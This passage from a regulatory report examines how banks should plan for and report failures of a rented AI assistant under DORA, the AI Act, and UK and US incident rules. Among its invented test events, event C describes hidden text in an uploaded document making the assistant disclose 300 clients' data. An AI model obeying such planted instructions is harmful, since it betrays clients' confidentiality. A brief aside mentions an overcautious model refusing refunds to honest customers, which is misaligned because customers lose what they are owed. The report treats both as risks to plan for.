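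A California judge has since found the designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). An ordinary bank could keep using Claude throughout, though one with defence contracts would have had to check where it used the model.

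The second action came without warning on 12 June, when Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the US. Anthropic shut the models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the suspension lasted 18 days. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the suspension began, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), so few firms can have built important services on it.

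The Risk.net article *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that the restrictions still led foreign banks to diversify, because they feared another sudden withdrawal. Of all these cases, only the October 2025 outage is documented as having interrupted services at financial firms, so the others are examples of what could happen.

### What the exit plan must contain

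DORA requires firms to have an exit strategy for vendor services that support critical or important functions. The firm must be able to leave the vendor without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the continuity and quality of its services to clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

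A 2024 technical standard on contracts under DORA requires exit plans to cover persistent interruption, failed delivery and unexpected termination. The plan must be realistic, and its timetable must fit the contract's termination terms, so an eight-week plan does not comply if the vendor can terminate on 30 days' notice. The DORA requirement that comes closest to describing the events of June 2026 is in the separate standard on ICT risk, which requires recovery plans to consider political instability, including in the supplier's home country where relevant.

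For UK banks, the PRA's outsourcing statement distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed exit", such as one that follows a supplier's collapse. Firms need a plan for both in every material outsourcing arrangement. The PRA does not prescribe the method, so a firm may move the work to another supplier or take it back in-house. In a stressed exit, the firm should still be able to keep its important business services within their impact tolerances.

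In their 2023 guidance, the US agencies suggest planning how to transfer the activity, bring it in-house or stop it, taking account of cost, timing and data. Stopping is realistic when staff can do the work. None of the three regimes requires a second vendor, but DORA's reference to quality makes it hard to defend a poor substitute, such as a fallback that keeps answering customers but makes three times as many mistakes.

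### Ways to replace the model

The example bank has five main options. The figures below are invented and based on annual costs of €100,000 per engineer and €50,000 per member of the disputes staff. For comparison, the assistant normally gets 48 of its 1,600 daily disputes (3%) wrong.

| Fallback | Extra cost per year | Time to switch | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second vendor, live | €200,000 (two engineers) | 10 minutes | 3.5% wrong, or 56 a day |
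| Second vendor, on standby | €50,000 (half an engineer) | 4 hours | 5% wrong, or 80 a day |
| Smaller open-weight model in-house | €350,000 (two engineers, and €600,000 of servers over four years) | 30 minutes | 8% wrong, or 128 a day |
| Rules-based form | €25,000 (a quarter of an engineer) | 10 minutes | Records disputes but decides none |
| Human staff | €3.7 million (74 more people) | Next morning | Longer waits; accuracy depends on training |

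A live second vendor handles a share of the disputes every day, perhaps 10%. The bank's total number of requests stays the same, so the extra cost comes mostly from maintaining two sets of instructions and tests. In return, the bank finds many faults in the second route during ordinary use.

The standby vendor is cheaper, but switching to it takes four hours, which is longer than the average Anthropic disruption in Wu's registry. The bank would often finish switching after its main vendor had recovered. Standby is better suited to a withdrawal that lasts weeks. Without any fallback, the bank falls behind by 1,100 disputes a day, so an 18-day suspension like the one in June would leave a backlog of 19,800.

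A bank can keep using an open-weight model if the developer closes or stops serving it, because the bank has its own copy. But the bank needs somewhere to run the model, and BaFin observes that many AI systems cannot operate without cloud services. Small models can now run on ordinary devices, though Notebookcheck notes that they don't match the large cloud models.

The customer enters the card, the date and the amount on the rules-based form, which then opens a case. The form can't interpret a confused account of a fraud, but it gives the customer a record and sends the dispute to staff. Wu gives some evidence that software built this way keeps working during AI outages. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, about a third fewer traders released new trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain, apparently because developers needed AI to write them. Programs already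 running did not need AI and kept trading.

Human staff are the most flexible fallback, but keeping them in reserve is expensive. The bank would need 74 additional people, each handling 15 disputes a day, to cover the shortfall. Training employees from other departments would cost much less, if those departments can spare them.

Another model from the same vendor is easy to add to any of these. It would have worked as a fallback in June, because the order covered only two models, but it would probably have failed on 3 September, when Anthropic's list of affected models included several generations.

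For the example bank, a live second vendor with the form looks like the best choice. Together they cost €225,000 a year, about 6% of the cost of the extra staff, and the bank can still use the form to record disputes if both vendors are down.

### Why the assistant does not carry over cleanly

Developers write a model's standing instructions by trial and error. If the old model was too quick to approve refunds, they may have added three warnings about fraud. A more cautious model given the same warnings could refuse refunds to honest customers. Models also differ in which requests they refuse and how they handle conflicting instructions.

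Tool connections break in less visible ways. To request a refund, a model produces structured data, which the bank's software carries out. Vendors use different formats for these requests and for sending them piece by piece. Some firms put a gateway, a program that translates and routes requests, in front of several vendors, but this adds another thing that can fail. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five gateway failures and concludes that the worst are silent, because the system reports success and passes the standard health checks. In one, two pieces of data collided and corrupted a tool request, and in another, the conversation lost part of its history. Both researchers work for Metriqual, and five cases can't show how common such failures are, but the example bank has to prevent corrupted refund requests.

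The bank would also have to rebuild its evaluations. A test that compares answers with the old model's wording will fail a correct answer phrased differently. If the bank uses one of the lost vendor's models to grade answers, it will need a new grader as well. Its document search may also stop working. Many search systems turn text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and embeddings from one vendor's model don't work with another's. The bank would have to recompute the embeddings for its whole library of dispute rules before the new assistant could search it.

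### How much a second vendor helps

A year has 8,760 hours. If a vendor is available for a share *a* of the time, its yearly downtime is (1 − *a*) × 8,760 hours. If two such vendors fail independently, both are down at the same time for (1 − *a*)² × 8,760 hours a year.

When both vendors run on one host, a host failure stops both. If the host causes a quarter of each vendor's downtime, close to the 27% that Wu attributes to upstream clouds, and each vendor is available 99.5% of the time, the host is down for 0.125% of the year, or 10.95 hours. The vendors' separate faults overlap for only about 7 more minutes, so both vendors are down at once for roughly 11 hours a year.

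| Availability of each vendor | One vendor | Two independent vendors | Two vendors on one host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.05% | 83 hours | 47 minutes | 21 hours |
| 99.5% | 44 hours | 13 minutes | 11 hours |
| 99.94% | 5.3 hours | 11 seconds | 1.3 hours |

If disputes arrive evenly through the day, the middle row implies that the assistant would be down for about 2,900 of them a year with one vendor, 15 with two independent vendors and 740 with two vendors on the same host. Adding a second vendor on the same host therefore cuts downtime by about three-quarters, but leaves about 50 times as much as two independent vendors would.

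These figures hold only if the bank switches vendors instantly. At Anthropic's average of 2.8 hours per disruption, 44 hours of downtime is about 16 outages a year. If each switch takes 10 minutes, the bank loses another 2.6 hours a year, far more than the 13 minutes when both vendors are down. Cutting the switch to one minute would bring total downtime to about half an hour. Wu's average leaves out disruptions shorter than an hour, so the bank would probably switch more often than this.

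Whether two vendors are independent also depends on what goes wrong. Two American vendors on separate clouds are unlikely to lose power together, but one export order could cover both. Buying the same model through a second host protects against the first host's outages and spares the bank most of the rewriting, but it doesn't help when the vendor retires the model. A large outage at one vendor can also disrupt another if thousands of customers switch to it and exhaust its capacity. It is nearly impossible to tell from outside which vendors share infrastructure, as Notebookcheck points out, so the bank has to ask them.

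### Running an exit test

The bank should begin with a specific loss, such as no answers from the main vendor from 10 a.m. on a busy weekday, or permanent withdrawal on 30 days' notice. It also needs to set pass marks in advance. It might require that at least 95% of customers get a case opened within ten minutes, that no more than 5% of disputes are handled incorrectly, and that nobody receives a refund twice.

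The bank first replays past disputes through the fallback with the refund function disconnected. If the results are good enough, it sends the fallback a small share of live disputes. It then blocks the connection to the main vendor at its own network for a full working day. The software should have to detect the loss itself, because it won't receive an instruction to switch in a real outage. A second exercise should slow the vendor's responses without stopping them, since many failures begin that way.

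The test for a permanent withdrawal takes longer. The team has to rebuild the assistant and its search index on the new model using only the bank's own files, and complete the tests and approvals within the notice period. If the team needs a prompt or log that exists only in the old vendor's account, the bank's plan has a gap.

Fallback capacity is easy to misjudge. If the fallback's quota covers 150 disputes an hour and 240 arrive during the lunchtime peak, 90 customers would get no answer, even though a test at midnight would have passed. Automatic switching can also come too late if it relies on the vendor's status page. Notebookcheck reported that on 3 September, user complaints rose before the official notices appeared.

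Some failures come from suppliers the bank has overlooked. VentureBeat warns that a customer-service tool may call a model on every ticket without its buyer knowing. The example bank might successfully switch its assistant to another vendor, then find that the program that sorts its telephone queue still depends on the old one. Blocking the old vendor across the whole network, rather than only changing a setting in the assistant, would reveal this dependency.

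People cause failures too. The engineer who knows how to switch may be on holiday, or nobody on the night shift may have authority to approve it. The standby instructions may be six months old and still include a fee that has since been withdrawn.

The bank should test the return to the main vendor separately. If the assistant requested a refund just before the outage and the fallback paid it, the recovered system may send the request again. The bank can prevent a second payment by giving each refund a unique number and refusing any number it has already paid. The exercise should include an interrupted refund to check that this works.

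## Deciding whether an AI failure must be reported in the EU

A bank may have to report a model failure to its supervisor even if a good fallback limits the harm. Under DORA, the bank first decides whether the failure is an ICT-related incident and then whether the incident is major. It must record every incident but report only the major ones.

Both decisions are fairly easy for an outage. They are harder when the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because DORA's definition requires that "security" be compromised, and the bank can read that word in two ways.

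### What counts as an incident

The European Union's regulation sets four conditions for an ICT-related incident, and a failure has to meet all of them.

| Condition | The example bank's assistant |
|---|---|
| "A single event or a series of linked events" | One outage, or a thousand wrong answers with the same cause |
| The firm did not plan it | A vendor's update can qualify even if the vendor planned it for months; the bank's own scheduled maintenance does not |
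| It compromises the security of network and information systems | Clear for outages and leaks, debatable for wrong answers |
| It harms the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or the firm's services | A leak harms confidentiality; a wrong answer about fees harms the service |

DORA takes its meaning of "security" from NIS2, an EU directive that defines it as the ability of systems to resist events that may compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services the systems offer. This covers much more than protection against attackers. For example, a broken disk that takes the assistant offline compromises its security in this sense, because the service is no longer available.

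Suppose the example bank charges €12 for a transfer abroad. The assistant reads the correct price list but tells a client that the transfer costs €2. Nobody has broken into the bank's systems, the price list is intact and the assistant is online.

On a narrow reading, the model's wrong answer is not an incident. The model produced likely text, as it always does, and nothing breached the system's defences. DORA requires both a compromise of security and harm to data or services, and the security condition would be redundant if every harm to a service counted as a compromise of security. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which contains the classification rules, describes a loss of data integrity as a "non-authorised modification of data", and the wrong answer did not change the bank's records.

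On a broad reading, a model quoting the wrong price is an incident. The NIS2 definition covers the integrity of services as well as data, and a service that quotes the wrong price arguably lacks integrity. DORA's definition of digital operational resilience covers the continued provision of financial services "and their quality". Supervisors also accept reports of failures that involve no attack. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) lists human error and process failure among the causes. If an employee's mistake can compromise security, a model's mistake arguably can too. A bank that prefers the narrow reading could reply that an employee who mistypes a price changes stored data, while a model that quotes the wrong price does not.

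BaFin's guide partly supports both readings, and it can't settle the question because it is non-binding. It leaves out hallucinations, but its chapter on reporting says the duty to report can cover incidents in AI systems. Its suggested measures include detecting ICT incidents from AI so that the firm can respond immediately to model errors, data loss or performance problems. BaFin doesn't specify whether a model error means a wrong answer or a technical fault. It also recommends that firms label AI-related incidents in their records and agree with cloud providers on how to report them.

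The broad reading goes too far if it covers every wrong answer. The assistant mishandles about 48 disputes a day, so the bank would have to record more than 17,000 incidents a year. The narrow reading covers too little, because an update could make half of all answers wrong without counting as an incident. A workable test is whether something changed. If the error rate stays at the level the bank measured and accepted before release, it is hard to identify an event. An update that pushes the rate well above that level is an event, and it has harmed the service. This test fits DORA's definition, although DORA does not prescribe it.

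Banks and payment firms must also report major payment-related incidents, which DORA defines as unplanned events, "whether ICT-related or not", that harm payment data or payment services. The meaning of security hardly matters for these incidents. If the assistant pays wrong refunds, the bank can't avoid a report by arguing that the model was working normally. Insurers don't have this duty under DORA, so an insurer whose assistant overpays claims would still have to decide whether the error compromised security.

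### When an incident is major

An incident is major only if it affects a critical service. This means that it affects systems that support critical or important functions, affects financial services that require authorisation or supervision, or involves successful malicious access to the firm's systems. The incident must also meet at least two of the following six thresholds.

| Criterion | The threshold is met if any of these applies |
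|---|---|
| Clients, financial counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients who use the affected service; more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of counterparts; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; any client or counterpart that matters especially to the firm's business or to the market |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; a likely loss of clients that materially affects the business |
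| Duration and downtime | The incident lasts more than 24 hours; an ICT service supporting a critical or important function is down for more than 2 hours |
| Geographical spread | Impact in two or more member states |
| Data losses | Harm to data that impairs the firm's business objectives or its compliance with regulation; malicious access that may lead to data losses |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000 |

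Meeting several conditions in one row still counts as meeting one threshold. A two-day outage is therefore major only if it also meets a second threshold, such as the number of clients affected. However, malicious, unauthorised access that succeeds and may lead to data losses makes an incident major without a second threshold.

How a firm measures an incident can change whether it must be reported. Downtime runs until the firm has provided any service that the outage delayed. If the assistant is down for 90 minutes and the bank needs another 50 to clear the queue, downtime is 2 hours and 20 minutes, which is over the limit. Duration runs from when the incident began, even if the bank noticed it a week later, as long as logs or other data show the start time. Costs include overtime and compensation, and the bank can't subtract money it later recovers. If it lacks exact numbers, it has to estimate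 them.

The threshold for geographical spread is less clear. It requires an impact in "two or more Member States", which ordinarily includes the bank's home country. But the article it refers to covers impact in "other Member States", so a bank could argue that the impact must reach two foreign countries. The ordinary reading seems better, and the difference matters for the example bank because it has clients in exactly two EU states.

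Incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Suppose the same fault at the host causes two outages of 70 minutes, each affecting 60,000 different clients. Neither outage reaches 2 hours or 100,000 clients, but together they last 140 minutes and affect 120,000. Firms must check for such patterns every month, apart from microenterprises and those under DORA's simplified framework. A bank that rents a model will often struggle to spot them, because vendors rarely publish the cause of an outage. However, the bank doesn't have to prove that the causes match, since the rule only requires the same "apparent" cause.

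### The deadlines

A major incident requires at least three reports. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025).

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | What happened, how the firm found out, which thresholds it met, which countries it affected |
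| Intermediate report | Within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed; an update once normal activity resumes | Type of incident, affected processes and infrastructure, temporary measures |
| Final report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report | Root causes, resolution, costs and losses |

If a firm classifies an incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it has four hours from that decision to report it. This rule suits language model failures, because the firm may need days to find out whether an answer was wrong and how many clients received it. The rule also weakens the 24-hour limit, since a firm that debates the meaning of "security" for a week can still file on time, although a supervisor would probably ask about the delay.

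When a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, many firms have until noon on the next working day. Banks don't get this extension for the first two reports. The largest euro-area banks report to their national authority, which must pass the report to the ECB immediately.

A bank that is unsure whether it must report an AI failure has good reason to report early, because the EU's reporting template lets firms correct earlier information and reclassify a major incident as non-major. If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, the bank must also tell those clients, without undue delay, about the incident and what it has done to limit the harm.

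### Five test events

The following invented events all concern the EU bank, whose 2 million clients can all use the assistant. Events A to D affect clients in both of its EU states. The bank has classified dispute handling as a critical function.

- **A:** The model is unavailable for 3 hours, affecting 260,000 clients.
- **B:** A vendor update makes the assistant misstate fees to 12,000 clients over nine days.
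- **C:** Hidden text in an uploaded document makes the assistant disclose 300 clients' data.
- **D:** With no attacker involved, the assistant issues 1,400 wrong refunds worth €180,000.
- **E:** The vendor gives ten days' notice that it will withdraw the model.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an incident? | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes, at least payment-related | Not yet |
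| Critical service affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Clients or transactions | Yes: 13% of clients | Probably not: 0.6% | No: 0.015% | Probably: 1,400 refunds | No |
| Reputation | Possible | Likely | Likely | Possible | No |
| Duration or downtime | Yes: 3 hours down | Yes: 216 hours | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Two member states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data losses | Possible | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | No |
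| Over €100,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably: €180,000 | No |
| Is it major? | Yes | Yes, if it is an incident | Yes | Very probably | No |

Event A is the clearest case because the outage exceeds both client limits and the two-hour limit, which makes it major even if the bank's home country doesn't count towards geographical spread. Clients are affected if they "are or were unable to make use of" the service. That could include all 2 million, but 260,000 is enough to exceed both client limits.

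The bank should not wait two hours before classifying the failure. If the model fails at 14:00 on a Friday and clients try the assistant at a steady rate, the number affected passes 100,000 after about 70 minutes. With clients in two member states, the incident is major by then. If the bank classifies it at 15:30, the initial notification is due by 19:30. If the bank files that notification at 19:00, the intermediate report is due by 19:00 on Monday.

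A working fallback could change the result. If the bank moves every conversation to a second vendor within ten minutes, clients lose the assistant for only that long, even though the first vendor's model is down for three hours. The European Commission's rules count the time a service is unavailable to clients or other users, so the bank could reasonably conclude that the outage does not meet the two-hour threshold. Far fewer clients would also be affected, probably about 14,000.

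Whether event B is an incident depends almost entirely on the definition. It is one under the test of whether something changed, because an update that the bank didn't plan changed the assistant's behaviour and harmed its service. Under the narrow reading it is not, because the fee data stayed correct and the assistant stayed online. If the fees were for card payments or transfers, the bank would also have to consider whether the errors harmed a payment service. If they did, event B would be a payment-related incident whatever "security" means.

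Once the bank accepts that event B is an incident, the thresholds are easy to meet. The event lasted nine days, far longer than the 24-hour threshold, and the errors reached clients in two states. Even without counting geographical spread, the second threshold would be met by repeated complaints, or by costs if compensation and other expenses averaged more than €8.33 for each of the 12,000 clients. Whether the client threshold is met depends on what "the affected service" means. If it means the whole assistant, the 12,000 clients are 0.6% of users. If it means only answering questions about fees, they are more than 10% when fewer than 120,000 clients use that service.

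In event C, the disclosure clearly harms confidentiality. It is less clear whether the fraudster gained "unauthorised access", which could make the incident major even if it doesn't meet a second threshold. Unauthorised access is the better description because the bank never allowed the fraudster to see 300 other people's records, even though the assistant fetched the data using its own access rights and the fraudster may have been an ordinary client who was allowed to log in and upload documents.

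The provision on malicious access applies only to access "not covered by" the general threshold for harm to data. Read literally, the provision means that an intrusion that has already damaged the bank's compliance must meet a second threshold to count as major, while one that only might cause data losses does not have to. The regulation's introduction resolves this by stating that malicious, unauthorised access to systems supporting critical functions should always count as major.

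Event C would probably be major even without malicious access. The leak meets the data-loss threshold because it harms the bank's compliance with data protection law, and it affects clients in two states. The bank must separately consider reporting the leak to the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of learning about it.

Event D is an incident under almost any reading, because wrong refunds harm a payment service and the definition of a payment-related incident has no security condition. If a software fault caused each refund to be paid twice, the event would also be an ordinary ICT-related incident. The argument over security arises only if the software worked and the model approved claims it should have rejected.

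The €180,000 in mistaken refunds appears to exceed the economic threshold, even if the bank later recovers most of it. A bank could dispute whether the refunds count, because the listed costs include stolen funds and compensation to customers, and a mistaken refund is not exactly either. But it would be hard to defend treating €180,000 wrongly paid out as no loss.

The transaction threshold is also likely to be met. The bank receives 2,000 disputes a day, so if each leads to at most one refund, 10% of the daily average is at most 200, and 1,400 is seven times that. If the affected service were all card payments, 1,400 would be a tiny share. Either way, the impact in two states can meet one of the two thresholds.

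The speed of the errors matters more for deciding whether there was an event at all. If the 1,400 refunds went out in one afternoon, something plainly broke. But the assistant usually mishandles 48 disputes a day, so if every error were a wrong refund, it would reach the same number in about 29 days. The bank might regard these errors as a normal part of the service, but the definition requires the event to be unplanned, and expecting some mistakes is different from planning them. The rule on recurring incidents could also combine errors with the same apparent cause. The bank should therefore decide in advance how far errors must exceed the accepted rate before it treats them as one incident, and should apply the same limit to total losses.

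Event E is not an incident on the day the notice arrives, because the assistant still works. The bank may voluntarily notify its supervisor of a "significant cyber threat", but the criteria for one include vulnerabilities and attackers' intentions, which don't fit a commercial withdrawal well. An ordinary call to the supervisor makes more sense. The bank must in any case tell the supervisor about any planned contract with a replacement vendor for this critical function.

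The event may become reportable on the tenth day. If the bank has a live second vendor, it can move its clients in minutes and has nothing to report. If it doesn't, and a replacement needs eight weeks of testing, the bank would have no tested model for 46 days. Shutting down the assistant would then exceed the same client and downtime thresholds as event A. Having ten days to prepare would give the bank a weak argument that it had planned the shutdown, because the vendor made the decision and the bank only arranged its response.

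### Reporting under the AI Act

Separately, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds an application on a rented model can therefore be a provider.

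A serious incident under the AI Act is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the provider of a stand-alone high-risk system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. DORA probably counts as such a law, so a bank would report an outage under DORA alone.

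Dispute handling is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so none of the five events would require a report under Article 73. Assessing whether a person can repay a loan is on the list. If the example bank used a language model for this and the model rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, the bank might have to report the discrimination under the AI Act. It would also have to report the failure under DORA if it met DORA's definition and thresholds. A bank that follows the narrow reading of "security" could therefore have to report under the AI Act but not under DORA.

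An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives the new date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73's reporting duty is in a different chapter, whose general start date was 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it starts on 2 December 2027 for a bank's credit model.

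The amendment also gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive supervision of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office will receive the serious-incident reports for the systems it supervises, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It would not supervise the example bank's assistant, because the bank built the application and another company built the model.

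Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. A model vendor might therefore report a failure to the AI Office while the banks using the model report it to their financial supervisors. Neither duty ensures that the banks see the vendor's report.

Firms have long wanted to send all these reports to one place. DORA required the European Supervisory Authorities to study, by January 2025, a single EU hub for reporting major ICT incidents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for reports under several laws, including DORA, NIS2 and data protection law. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment and does not appear to have become law by December 2026. For event C, the bank still has to deal with its financial supervisor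 and the data protection authority separately.

### The first EU-wide figures

In June 2026 the European Supervisory Authorities published the first annual report on major incidents under DORA. Financial firms reported 3,383 such incidents for 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm. Banks accounted for more than 60% and payment firms for another 16%. The authorities say this is partly because both groups had been reporting incidents under earlier rules since 2018.

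There were fewer separate failures than reports, because each affected firm reports the same event. Small banks in a group often share one technology provider, so a single fault can produce dozens of reports. The total leaves out about 15% of the year's notified incidents, for which the authorities had no final report by 5 February 2026.

Firms choose from five broad root causes and may select more than one. The right-hand column shows where the test events could fall.

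| Root cause | Share of major incidents | Test events that could fall here |
|---|---|---|
| System failure or malfunction | About 50% | A, if the bank's own connection failed; D, if software paid refunds twice |
| External event | 32% | A, if the vendor failed; B |
| Process failure | 19% | B or D, if the bank's tests or checks were inadequate |
| Human error | 12% | D, if an employee wrote a faulty instruction |
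| Malicious action | No comparable figure, but 10% of incidents were cybersecurity-related | C |

Failures at third parties caused 29% of major incidents. These third parties include technology suppliers, other financial firms and infrastructure providers, so the figure covers far more than model vendors. The year's events included an outage of the Eurosystem's main payment system in February and a power cut in Spain and Portugal in April.

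Almost 60% of incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, and only a few affected more than a million. 32% of incidents affected no transactions, and 26% affected fewer than 1,000. The report describes these two groups together as two-thirds of incidents, but they add up to 58%.

The authorities suggest that quick detection and effective responses limited the harm. That is plausible, but small incidents can also meet the thresholds. A three-hour outage that affects a few hundred clients in two countries can count as major, as can a leak of 300 clients' data. Reported costs are even less reliable. Almost 40% of incidents had no reported cost and about another 10% cost less than €1,000, although firms are supposed to include staff time spent on an incident. The authorities acknowledge that these results may reflect incorrect reporting.

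The published categories don't distinguish AI failures from other incidents. The five test events could fall under every root cause in the table, and each root cause would also cover incidents unrelated to AI. An outage at a model vendor would look the same as one at a payroll supplier. The report discusses AI only as a reason to strengthen cybersecurity, and ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) does the same. The 3,383 incidents may therefore include many AI failures or almost none.

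The underlying reports may contain more information. The draft template in the *Final report on RTS and ITS on content, format, timelines and procedures* has fields for detailed causes, other causes and a description of the root cause. An analyst could search the descriptions for models and vendors if the firms named them. BaFin's suggested label for AI incidents is voluntary and would help only within each firm's own records.

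The authorities also plan to analyse incident reports together with the registers of technology contracts, mainly to find failures that began at critical suppliers. This would work for a cloud host that many banks list as a direct supplier, but less well for a model vendor, which may appear in the registers only as a subcontractor, under several names or not at all. Changing the template won't reveal wrong answers if banks follow the narrow reading and don't report them.

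## Deciding whether an AI failure must be reported in the UK and US

The example bank's UK and US subsidiaries use the same assistant as their EU parent, so a fault that leads to a report under DORA may also concern UK and US supervisors. Neither country's main reporting rule has numerical thresholds like DORA's, so firms have to judge how serious a failure is. The two rules also cover different kinds of harm.

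### The UK rules from March 2027

On 18 March 2026 the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England published final rules on reporting incidents and suppliers, which take effect on 18 March 2027. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) uses the same definition of an operational incident as the PRA. Such an incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a firm's operations and either "disrupts the delivery of a service" to a user outside the firm or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of information relating or belonging to that user.

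The definition includes neither "security", the word that causes so much difficulty under DORA, nor "unplanned". Some firms asked the Prudential Regulation Authority to add "unplanned", but it refused because it cares about whether an incident is serious enough to threaten its objectives. It expects that well-managed planned interruptions rarely will be.

A firm reports an incident only if it also meets a threshold set by at least one regulator.

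| Regulator | The incident poses a risk to |
|---|---|
| FCA | Consumers, through "intolerable levels of harm" from which they cannot easily recover |
| | The safety and soundness of the firm or other market participants |
| | Market stability, market integrity or confidence in the UK financial system |
| PRA | The firm's safety and soundness |
| | Policyholders' protection (insurers only) |
| | UK financial stability (systemically important banks and certain insurers only) |

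About 43% of the 65 respondents who commented on the FCA's proposed thresholds disagreed with them, and some asked for numerical ones. The FCA decided that no set of numbers would suit firms of such different sizes. It also chose not to tie reporting to important business services or impact tolerances, because a data leak can harm customers without interrupting any important business service. The FCA expects firms that have an impact tolerance to report before they breach it.

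Around 90% of FCA-regulated firms will send one short form with ten required questions. Banks, insurers, payment firms and some others will fill in a longer form in three phases.

| Phase | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Initial | As soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that the incident meets a threshold; payment service providers have 4 hours from first detecting it |
| Intermediate | As soon as practicable after each significant change |
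| Final | Within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 in exceptional circumstances |

A bank that offers payment accounts is a payment service provider under UK law, so the four-hour limit probably applies when a failure of the assistant affects payments. That limit is hard to meet when the failure is a wrong answer. For example, if staff notice some odd refunds at 9:00 and need until 15:00 to establish that thousands of customers are affected, they will have missed the 13:00 deadline. However, the FCA says it will not penalise firms for reporting late when an incident reaches a threshold only after it escalates.

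The FCA mentions AI as one reason for collecting better data, since suppliers now deliver services through "transformative technological innovations like AI". Its guidance for firms, *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026), has no AI example. In the closest example, an analyst uploads the wrong payment configuration file. A reconciliation check then misses mismatched transactions, the firm sends incorrect settlement instructions, and money goes to the wrong people.

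The example helps classify AI errors because the software kept running while it did the wrong thing, as an assistant does when it pays the wrong refunds. But the firm's mistakes in the example also delayed payments and kept customers from their money, whereas a wrong answer about a fee doesn't interrupt any service.

The part of the definition about information covers some of these cases. The Prudential Regulation Authority lists information "becoming inaccurate or incomplete" among the harms to data that firms should consider. If the assistant writes a false summary into a customer's dispute file, information about that customer has become inaccurate. But the customer's records are still correct if the assistant only misquotes the price list in a chat, and the bank could argue that the definition does not apply.

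The UK rules on suppliers cover products and services whether or not the firm is outsourcing work. A firm must notify the regulators before it enters or significantly changes a material arrangement, and must submit a register of these arrangements every year. The UK definition, unlike DORA's, is not limited to ongoing services, so a one-off purchase of a model could count. If the EU parent runs the assistant for the UK subsidiary, the subsidiary must report this intragroup arrangement if it is material, because the parent depends on an outside host.

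### What UK firms must report until then

Until March 2027, UK firms have more general reporting duties. The FCA's Principle 11 requires a firm to disclose anything of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice", and its rule SUP 15.3.1R covers matters with a serious regulatory impact. The PRA relies on its Fundamental Rule 7 and its general notification rules. Payment firms, though, already have the four-hour limit.

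These duties do not depend on a definition of "incident", so they can cover an assistant that misleads thousands of customers even if every system is working. They are also vague, and the FCA found that many firms reported incidents several days after detecting them, which is one reason for the new deadlines.

The general duties will continue alongside the new rules. A firm will not have to file an incident report for a near miss, such as an attack that failed or a fault it contained in time, but it will still have to consider whether the regulator would expect to hear about it.

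### The US 36-hour rule

The US banking agencies' rule, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (Federal Register, 2021), has applied since May 2022 and sets two tests.

The failure must first be a "computer-security incident". This is an occurrence that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system, or of the information that the system "processes, stores, or transmits". It doesn't have to involve an attacker. The agencies included incidents "from whatever cause", although two commenters wanted to exclude accidents.

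The incident must then be serious enough to count as a "notification incident". It must have materially disrupted or degraded one of the following, or be reasonably likely to do so:

- the bank's ability to carry out its operations or serve a material portion of its customers
- a business line whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or franchise value
- operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability.

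The bank measures a material loss against the whole organisation, so even a large refund error may be too small to count as material. The agencies' examples of reportable incidents include attacks that block access to accounts for more than about four hours, a failed upgrade that causes widespread outages, and a system failure that forces the bank to activate its recovery plan.

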